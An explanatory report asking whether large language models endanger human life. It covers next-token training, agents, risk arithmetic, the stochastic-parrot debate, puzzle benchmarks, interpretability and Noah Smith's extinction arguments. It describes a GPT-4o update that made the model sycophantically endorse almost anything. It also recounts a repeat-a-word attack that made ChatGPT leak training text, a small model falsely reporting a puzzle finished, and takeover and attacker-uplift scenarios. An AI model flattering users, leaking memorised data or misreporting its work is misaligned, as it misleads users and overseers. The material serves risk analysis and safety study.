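# Do large language models endanger human life, or only bore and misinform us?

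## What is a language model, and what counts as a risk to life?

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. People have disagreed about how much harm these models can do since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some hold that the models only recombine the text in their training data, so at worst they bore or mislead us. Others hold that the models' abilities, and the jobs people give them, could kill individual people, thousands in a day, or everyone.

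### Predicting the next word

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, suppose the text so far is "Adults may take two tablets every six ..." and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only four continuations are possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

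| Next word | Probability | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| hours | 0.90 | 0.994 |
| days | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| minutes | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| weeks | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Software then draws one word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step several hundred times produces a page of prose. With the probabilities in the middle column, three runs in a hundred end in "minutes", which for most painkillers is a dangerous instruction. Developers can increase the chance of drawing the most likely words, for example by having the software square each probability and rescale the results so that they add up to one. With the resulting probabilities, shown in the right-hand column, "minutes" turns up about once in a thousand runs.

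The probabilities come from training. The model starts with random settings, and a training program runs it over an enormous body of text, comparing each prediction with the word that follows. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the next word is "hours" and the model gave it a probability of 0.90, the penalty is 0.105; if the model gave it 0.03, the penalty is 3.5. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the settings slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty measures how well the predictions match the text, not whether the text is true, so a mistake that many people have written down counts as a good prediction. This arithmetic does not settle the dispute over whether a network can learn to predict text well without understanding anything.

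### What later training adds

A model that has completed only this first stage continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers fix this with instruction training, in which they train the model further using the same calculation but different text, made up of example exchanges in which a good answer follows a request.

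In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the answers that scored well. The score may depend on whether the answer to a maths problem is right, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. After this stage, the model produces the sort of text that earned high scores, so it is no longer quite accurate to say that it predicts what people would write.

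That cuts both ways for safety. Developers use the same methods to make a model refuse requests for dangerous help, and these refusals, together with filters and monitoring, make up its safeguards. But if the people who score answers like agreement, training rewards agreement, and the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, recalls an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that was supposed to make it more personable. For one weekend users could get it to endorse just about anything, and then OpenAI withdrew the update. (Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic, the company that trains Claude. He warns readers that he stands to gain if language models succeed.)

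### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot is one product that a company can build from a language model. A person types a message, the chatbot replies with text, and nothing else happens until the person acts on the reply.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that its output is used as commands, code or messages. The Australian Computer Society described the loop in Operator, one of OpenAI's first agents. The system takes a screenshot, reasons about the next step, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot, until it finishes the task or needs a human. The model still produces tokens, but some of them specify actions such as a mouse click, which a program carries out.

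Agents have since taken on larger tasks and need less prompting. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own computer in July 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave the example of planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The company's newer agents, called dots, are always on and act without a request, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A dot can watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites and pay for things, but the user must confirm each payment. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* adds that dots can book restaurants and order groceries, and that users can watch and stop the tasks on a screen. None of these tasks sounds lethal. The number of human steps between a model's text and its effect will matter later in this report, and with an agent that number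 may be zero.

### How many people use them

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. At a press briefing in December, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million who pay, according to Mediasat, which cites Business Insider. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's earlier announcements of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October.

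Other companies have audiences of roughly similar size. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, cites a billion people a month for Google's Gemini app and, as of autumn 2025, more than a billion a month for Meta AI. It also points out that monthly figures can't be compared with weekly ones, because a monthly count includes everyone who used the service even once that month. The services' totals can't be added together either, because many people use several, and the companies do the counting themselves. Still, 1.2 billion is a reasonable round number for the largest single service. Agents reach far fewer people, because dots come only with paid plans and roughly one in twelve ChatGPT users pays.

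### Probability times severity

Risk, in the usual technical sense, is probability times severity. For deaths, this means that the expected number is the number of people exposed times each person's chance of dying.

Suppose that using a chatbot carried a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. That risk is negligible for any one user, but across 1.2 billion users it comes to 1,200 deaths a year. Much of the disagreement over whether these systems are "safe" comes from one person talking about the individual risk while another talks about the total. Carlini makes the point about the total without numbers. He writes that a model may respond well in almost every conversation about suicide, but when it talks with millions of vulnerable people, "someone dies".

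The average can also hide where the risk falls. If 99% of users face no danger and the remaining 1% each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying per year, the total is again 1,200 deaths, all among 12 million people. Most users could then truthfully report that they have never seen anything alarming.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The multiplication turns a rate into a number of deaths, but the rate has to come from evidence, and it is hard to infer from mortality statistics. Several million of any 1.2 billion people die each year from all causes, and 1,200 more deaths would be too few to distinguish from normal variation.

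"Risk to life" means the chance that people die who would otherwise have lived, taking into account how many die. This is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model, so it includes lives saved. If good advice from chatbots prevents more deaths than bad advice causes, the net effect is fewer deaths, though that is no comfort to a family who lost someone because of bad advice.

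### Sole causes and contributing causes

A sole cause is enough to bring about a death, whereas a contributing cause does so only in combination with other things, such as an illness, distress, a weapon or a careless employer. Text is hardly ever the sole cause of a death, because somebody or something has to act on it, but its contribution can still be large. Carlini draws a comparison with the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, which had no single cause but in which social media played a "determining role", in the words of the chairman of the United Nations fact-finding mission.

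In principle, the counterfactual effect lets us count chatbots' contributions to deaths. Suppose four in a million people would die of some cause each year without chatbots, and five in a million die with them. Among 1.2 billion users, that means 6,000 deaths a year instead of 4,800, so chatbots account for 1,200. Yet a coroner who examined all 6,000 cases might be unable to identify anyone who would certainly have lived without chatbots. Because courts judge particular deaths and epidemiologists compare rates, they can reach different conclusions about the same product without either being wrong.

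### One death, many deaths, everyone

Risks to life range in severity from a single death, to an event that kills dozens, thousands or millions of people (a mass-casualty event), to extinction. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people or, at the extreme, causes extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about how far up this scale language models could reach. In *Binary humans, nuanced AI*, a 2024 blog post, Wheatley expects disasters comparable to the Bhopal gas leak or the Chernobyl reactor accident, because he thinks the task someone gave the system limits the damage. He notes that this makes him an optimist by the standards of AI safety researchers, and he offers no calculation to support his judgement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that artificial superintelligence, if built, would kill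 everyone, which is the far end of the scale. Carlini mostly disagrees with the book, but thinks its critics should answer it with arguments rather than dismiss it as science fiction.

One weakness of multiplying probability by severity is that it gives the same result for risks that differ in how much we can learn from experience. If 1.2 billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million chance of death every year, about 1,200 die annually, and doctors, regulators and engineers can learn from those deaths. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a single disaster that kills all 1.2 billion also gives an expected 1,200 deaths a year, but the chance that it happens even once in a century is about one in ten thousand. A record with no deaths is therefore strong evidence against the first risk but almost no evidence against the second.

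### Four routes from text to death

For a model's output to kill someone, it has to pass through one of four hands.

1. **The user acts on it.** Someone takes the wrong dose, or puts off going to hospital, or, as families allege in lawsuits against OpenAI, finds encouragement for suicide. The user's own doubt, or a friend's, can break the chain.
2. **An attacker is helped by it.** Here the question is uplift: how much more someone achieves with a model than with a search engine or a textbook. Wheatley recalls the bungled terrorist plots of the years after 2001 and asks what the shoe bomber might have managed if he could have talked through the ways his plan might fail. Safeguards can break this chain, and so can a lack of skill or materials.
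3. **An institution relies on it.** Two New York lawyers got into trouble for letting ChatGPT do their work. Nobody died of that, but hospitals and armies also run on documents. During the Cold War, Soviet and American warning systems mistook the sun and the moon for incoming attacks, as Wheatley recounts, and people stepped in. Those systems were not language models. The example shows what a human check is worth when the person doing the checking is willing to disbelieve the machine.
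4. **Software carries it out.** Carlini describes programmers who connect a model to their company's live database without checking its output, and then lose the database. Put a chemical plant where the database was and the same mistake could kill. What stands in the way is whatever the engineers built: limits on access, a confirmation step, an off switch.

Some routes lead to death because the model fails, as when it gives a wrong dose, and others because it works, as when it helps an attacker plan. Carlini separates these cases with a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort uses of AI by whether the technology works and whether it does harm. Better models should make deaths from errors rarer and deaths from attacks more likely, so someone worried about attackers shouldn't be reassured to hear that models make stupid mistakes or that they keep improving.

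### Five ways to compare harms

A death, a false rumour and a tedious essay are all harms of a sort, and ranking them requires more than counting how often each occurs. The ranking depends mostly on five criteria.

Severity is how bad an outcome is for the people it affects. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. A company can restore a database from a backup and a newspaper can print a correction, but nobody can undo a death. Whether deaths happen separately or all at once also matters, because a disaster can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that cope with scattered deaths, and extinction would leave nobody to recover.

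The time it takes to notice and correct the error also matters. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after a weekend because the flattery was so blatant that examples spread online. A fault that appears only in long private conversations, or only when an agent is in an unusual situation, can last much longer.

The last criterion is whether the people who bear the risk accepted it. Someone who modifies a model to run his own machinery and gets hurt chose to take that risk. A chatbot user made some choice too, but a lonely sixteen-year-old has hardly weighed the risk. Passengers on an aeroplane that an attacker targets and people who live near the chemical plant did not agree to the risk they face.

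Boredom ranks low on all five criteria. Carlini's example is a model that knows only about five jokes, which kills nobody, and the listener notices at once and can walk away. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading content whether or not anyone intends to deceive, can rank low or high. Most of it does little harm and can be corrected, but a false claim about a medicine or an evacuation route can kill people, including some who never read it, before anyone catches the error.

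## Do language models only repeat patterns from their training text?

The claim that language models "only repeat patterns" could mean that they copy, so that every sentence is a scrap of training text or several scraps joined together. It could also mean that they fail on problems unlike those in their training data, or that they understand nothing they produce. People often make these claims together, and it is easy to establish one and then treat the other two as established.

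Whether a language model copies its training text is a separate question from whether it understands anything. A pocket calculator can correctly work out a sum that nobody has typed in before, without copying the answer or understanding arithmetic. A tourist reading aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook is only copying, and may understand none of it. So if a model recites a stranger's phone number, that is evidence of copying, not of whether the model understands. A model that solves a new maths problem could also be doing so without understanding, as a calculator does.

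### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument is about understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but he is very good at statistics. Eventually he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself.

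For a while this works, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. But B used to answer messages with similar wording by saying "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied, because she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs O to tell her how to make a weapon from them, and O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller tried A's plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

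The story relies on a definition of meaning. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of things people intend to get across with them. Meaning is then a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. Understanding is recovering *i* from *e*. The intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants the listener to open. Someone who has only ever seen expressions has seen only half of each pair, and seeing more expressions doesn't help them work out the other half.

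Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but its training data doesn't show what any program does when it runs. Then somebody asks it for a program's output. They grant that this test is ridiculous, and say it is useful for that reason, because it tests the model on something its training data lacks.

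*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". If so, neither GPT-2's silly answer nor a later chatbot's sensible advice about bears settles whether the argument is right.

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data that labels how two passages relate. They also accept an objection to their Java example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, so a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to what the code means. Reinforcement learning on code that has to pass tests provides similar feedback. Read strictly, then, the argument covers GPT-2 and the first stage of training for a current model, but not the finished model, and it can't show how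 much meaning the later stages add.

The term "stochastic parrot" came a year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" refers to the random draw from those probabilities. The definition contains two of the three claims, one about copying (the model stitches together sequences it has observed) and one about understanding (it does so without reference to meaning). According to the paper, readers supply the missing meaning because people automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions behind any fluent text.

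### How much do models copy?

Models do copy some of their training text, occasionally at length. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, used statistical tests to pick 1,800 that might be copied, and confirmed that 604 of these appeared word for word in the training data. One contained a real person's contact details. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note that larger models were easier to extract training text from than smaller ones.

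Instruction training hid the memorization of training text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began producing passages of training text. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different verbatim passages.

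Neither experiment suggests that copying accounts for most of what models write, and a rough count shows that it can't. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each word of a twenty-word sentence, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. A training set of a hundred trillion words contains at most 10¹⁴ runs of twenty words, so no more than one in a million of those sentences could be in it. Most long sentences that chatbots or people write are new in the sense that they don't appear in the training text.

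The model still recombines smaller pieces, but so does anyone who writes English using existing words. Recombination is a serious objection only if it limits what the model can produce, and we can judge that by how well models solve unfamiliar problems.

### Kiwis, disks and a very small boat

For a while, the evidence suggested that language models might only repeat patterns from their training text. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from a popular test of school mathematics into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A pupil who can solve the original can solve the variants, but most models scored lower on them. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

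Then the researchers added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, but several models subtracted the five. Additions like this cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. One would expect this from a system that had linked phrases like "but five of them" with subtraction and didn't understand the situation, and it was good evidence about the models of 2024.

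Several of the same researchers followed it with a much more famous study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer. They used puzzles because a puzzle can grow without its rules changing and a simulator can check every move. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without the long working, 25 times at each puzzle size, and also scored OpenAI's o3-mini.

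In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. On the smallest puzzles, models that answered without writing out long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones, which for Hanoi meant around eight disks.

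The reasoning models began to write out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room for more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the reply that got the most attention. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of its objections applies to long answers in general. If each token is right with probability *p* and the answer has *T* tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*ᵀ, which is less than 37% when *p* = 0.9999 and *T* = 10,000. The same calculation works for moves, and the table gives the chance of solving Hanoi without a mistake if every move is equally reliable. The two reliability figures are made up.

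| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance if 99% of moves are right | Chance if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the 99% column, a steady 1% error rate alone produces what looks like a collapse of reasoning. Any clerk copying out a thousand lines has the same problem.

But a constant chance of error on each move doesn't explain all of the Apple group's results. If it did, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past the hundredth move with ten disks, yet went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Bad luck in drawing tokens at random doesn't explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random draws it still solved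 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

Lawsen also argues that models stop early to avoid running out of room, and quotes one that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". But he estimates ten tokens a move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the twelve-disk solution, and he concedes that the collapse comes well before that. The Apple group also found that the first illegal move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255, and a decision to stop early doesn't explain an error in the middle of the list.

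His strongest criticism concerns another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. The Apple group had tested six or more pairs with three seats and marked the models wrong for not finding a solution. They have since dropped those cases, but they maintain that the result stands because the models mostly failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

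Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results support one side on River Crossing and the other on Hanoi. On River Crossing, limited to cases with a solution, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, which include the three-pair case, and struggled only with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The early collapse the Apple group reported was therefore specific to the models it tested. On Hanoi, the Spanish team asked for only a few moves at a time, so that length was not a problem, and Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four disks up, often repeating the same legal moves in a loop.

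### Planning and carrying out the plan

Lawsen instead asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, although he admits that he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems, because textbooks have printed the Hanoi program for decades and a model could have memorised it. The Apple group refused to allow programs for this reason. The exercise does show that a model can produce a correct general method and still fail to carry it out by hand.

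Later work supports that distinction. *LEAD* (2026) uses two of Apple's puzzles and cites recent findings that failures on long tasks often come from errors in execution rather than an inability to plan. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It plays correctly for 22 moves, then illegally puts disk 5 on top of disk 3. It makes more illegal moves and reports at move 63 that the puzzle is finished, though the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

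Models differ widely in how many steps they can complete before making a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models add up the numbers attached to a list of keys, and measured the longest list each could handle in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If mistakes are independent, 80% accuracy means about one mistake in 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 10,000 for GPT-5. GPT-5 can therefore do a job 18 times as long, though a person looking at single steps would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

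Access to tools affects what models can do more than anything else. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems that chain many steps together. On the problems with the most steps, their accuracy was about 1% without tools, but 44 of 50 answers were right when they could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues object that getting the right answer from software doesn't prove that a model can reason, just as a student with a computer hasn't shown that she can integrate. That objection is fair when testing the model's own reasoning, but an agent acts on the world using the model and its tools together.

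Models newer than the ones Apple tested still hit limits when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the method to nine families of puzzles and to models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution gets too long for a model to keep track of the disks. These experiments came out before this autumn's strongest models, so we don't know where the limit is now.

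### Problems nobody had solved

A long Tower of Hanoi solution is tedious but contains nothing new. Problems whose answers were nowhere in the training text are a better test of the claim about unfamiliar problems, and results on them changed quickly in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests models on small games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. Human testers could solve all of the games, while the best model at launch scored 0.50%. On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the same standard supporting software, which makes the two scores comparable. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Companies can train their models on games in the same style, so part of the rise may reflect practice.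 But practice that carries over to games the model has never seen is learning in the usual sense of the word, rather than copying.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% this September and then solved the one problem that no AI had managed. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set. The corrections may explain a little of the rise, but they can't explain much of it.

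Somebody already knew the answers to those problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step of an argument. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. Mathematicians will need months to check all the manuscripts, and some of the papers may turn out to be wrong. But if even a few dozen of the new theorems are correct, the model did not copy those answers from a page in its training data.

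It is no longer reasonable to claim as a general rule that models fail on anything unfamiliar, though that was a reasonable reading of the kiwi problem in 2024. It is still true that models without tools have tended to make mistakes in long calculations that must be exact, sometimes on puzzles that a patient child could finish.

### Looking inside the network

Test scores show whether an answer is right but not how the network arrived at it, so other researchers examine the network's internal computations.

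The classic experiment used the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. To rule out memorising, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games. On the removed games, this copy's error rate was still only about 0.02%.

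They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it got 98.3% of squares right. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the model had learned an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

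The Othello model's situation is close to the octopus's, since it learned only from lists of moves. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn hidden structure, such as grammar, from form alone, but they deny that this structure is meaning. They could therefore say that the Othello board is a kind of grammar for move lists, and that the model does not know it is playing a game.

Full-sized models are harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a simplified stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is made of components they call features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a place or a type of answer. In one example, they ask the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

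1. "Dallas" and "state" switch on features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the question.
2. "Capital" switches on features that push towards naming a capital city.
3. These two groups together switch on features that favour the word "Austin".
4. The model outputs "Austin".

The researchers then turned down the Texas features and put in California features from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored sentence about Dallas could not produce that answer, because it is wrong for the question in the prompt. The network had looked up the state and then that state's capital, so swapping the state changed the answer.

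The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, which does look like plain association. Both routes operate at once, so the question of whether the model recalls or reasons may have no single answer, even for one short sentence. The model's explanation of its own arithmetic looks more like repetition of training text. When it adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the size of the sum and another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, a method it didn't use but that schoolbooks teach.

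Anthropic sells the model, and its researchers say the method gives them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. We can't infer from a handful of traced examples how the model produces most of its answers, but they do show that it produces some in this way.

### Where the sceptics stand now

Bender's position hasn't changed much. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), a joint interview with her co-author, the sociologist Alex Hanna, she says that language models manipulate only form, and that readers supply the meaning so automatically that they don't notice doing it. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise tell the same story about all-powerful machines, and that this story helps sell the product. Whether lacking a mind makes a system safe is a separate question.

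She has also said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, according to a report on her lecture at Harvey Mudd College in The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, the remark is wrong. The shortest solution to the five-disk Hanoi puzzle has 31 moves. Someone who chose among the legal moves at random, never undoing the last one, would find it about once in two billion attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle nearly every time. She may mean that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which isn't directed at truth. That is a much better point, at least about the first stage of training, but it fits less well with later training that rewards correct proofs and working code.

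Two other well-known sceptics make claims that are easier to test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Either of them could be right even if all 722 manuscripts turn out to be sound, since a machine that excels at proofs may still be very bad at running a kitchen. They disagree with the AI companies about how capable this technology can become, and the next few years should settle much of that dispute.

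No such test is in sight for the claim about understanding. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. If that is so, no benchmark score can be evidence against their view. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980 with his Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Searle grants that the answers are perfect and asks whether anybody in the room understands them. The standard reply is that the whole system understands them, even though the person doesn't. Philosophers have debated this for more than forty years.

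Interpretability research adds new evidence to this debate, because researchers can for the first time examine some of the rules a model follows. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise an endless list of messages and replies to keep up a conversation. The Othello and Dallas experiments suggest that a model can instead use reusable parts that represent boards, states and capitals, and combine them to answer questions nobody has asked before. People who think understanding consists of having such parts and using them properly will say that models have some of it, while those who think it requires a body, a life among other people or an intention to communicate will say that models have none, even if they accept every experimental result described here.

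## If a model only produces text, does it follow that it is harmless?

Nobody has to settle what understanding is before asking whether language models are dangerous. Suppose the pattern-repetition view is right, and a model only recombines what it has read and understands none of it. Many people conclude that it can't hurt anyone. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. A language model only outputs text.
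2. The text recombines material that is already available.
3. Recombining available material doesn't put anyone in more danger.
4. Therefore a language model adds no danger.

People rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

"Stochastic parrot" is often used as shorthand for this argument, but the paper that introduced the phrase, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warns that readers may imagine a mind behind fluent text. Its authors also criticised talk of an AI takeover in a 2023 statement. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, cites that statement for the view that such talk distracts from more immediate harms. They think alarm about a takeover is misplaced, but they have never claimed that the models are harmless.

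### Noah Smith's six ways to die

The economist Noah Smith made a careful version of the argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, a 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion. He wrote that we usually judge how clever people are by talking to them, because in humans good conversation comes with other abilities, such as planning, but that in a language model it needn't. He compared the models to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve, which everyone assumes is attached to an arm.

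Smith then listed six ways in which humanity could die out fairly quickly, and explained why a language model wouldn't bring them about.

| Way to die | Why Smith dismissed the model's part in it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Letting a chatbot's answer launch missiles would be absurd. Any AI in charge of them would be another kind of program, one that doesn't work with text. |
| Bioweapons | A model could probably explain how to make them, but only by repeating sources that a determined reader could find. |
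| Other weapons of mass destruction, or an asteroid strike | He gave the same answer for all such weapons, and didn't discuss asteroids separately. |
| Mass suicide | A model would have to talk us into it, and cults, despots and depression already do that to people. |
| Extermination by robots | Robots don't act by reading and interpreting text. |
| Environmental catastrophe | Again a model would have to persuade us, and we already do self-destructive things without one. |

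He added that a murderous model would have to start by killing everyone. If it first told people to bet all their money on one company's shares, or to cut off a leg, the news would spread and people would be on their guard.

Smith's post is about extinction, so it doesn't show that models are harmless, even if he was right on all six points. A model that can't kill eight billion people might still help to kill eight, or eight thousand. Several readers objected instead that hardly anyone in AI safety thought the chatbots of 2023 would destroy the world, and that people were worried about what the companies would build next.

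Smith's answer on persuasion also has a gap. He argued that if our weapons are vulnerable to anyone who can talk a human into using them, some zealot will eventually manage it, with or without a language model. He therefore wanted to protect the weapons against human craziness instead of slowing AI down. Protecting the weapons is sensible, but "eventually" may be a long time. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, or about 10% over a century. If language models doubled the yearly risk, the risk over a century would be about 18%. These invented numbers illustrate how a model could add a lot of danger to a world that was already unsafe.

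### Finding instructions and being able to use them

When discussing weapons, Smith compared a language model to a search engine. He wrote that terrorists might find their answers twice as fast as with Google, but that this wouldn't change the risk of extinction. People still make this comparison. In 2026 a commenter on Noahpinion called AI little more than a better way of searching Google, and thought an attacker could do just as well with Google.

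Comparing a model to a library works if the attacker's problem is finding the information, but often the problem is using it. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps to make, and a novice with a search engine has an even chance of getting each step right. He gets through all ten about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If a patient tutor looks at what went wrong and suggests what to try next, raising his chance at each step to 80%, he succeeds about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). That is about a hundred times as often, even though the tutor told him nothing that wasn't in a library.

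A bad tutor has the opposite effect. If the model's mistakes cut the novice's chance of success at each step to 40%, he completes the whole task about once in ten thousand attempts. Smith was hoping for something like this in 2023, when he wrote that chatbots' tendency to make things up would probably lead terrorists to blow themselves up, or at least waste their resources. Whether a model helps or hinders an attacker therefore depends on how good its advice is, which can be measured in trials with real people, such as the biology trials described later in this report.

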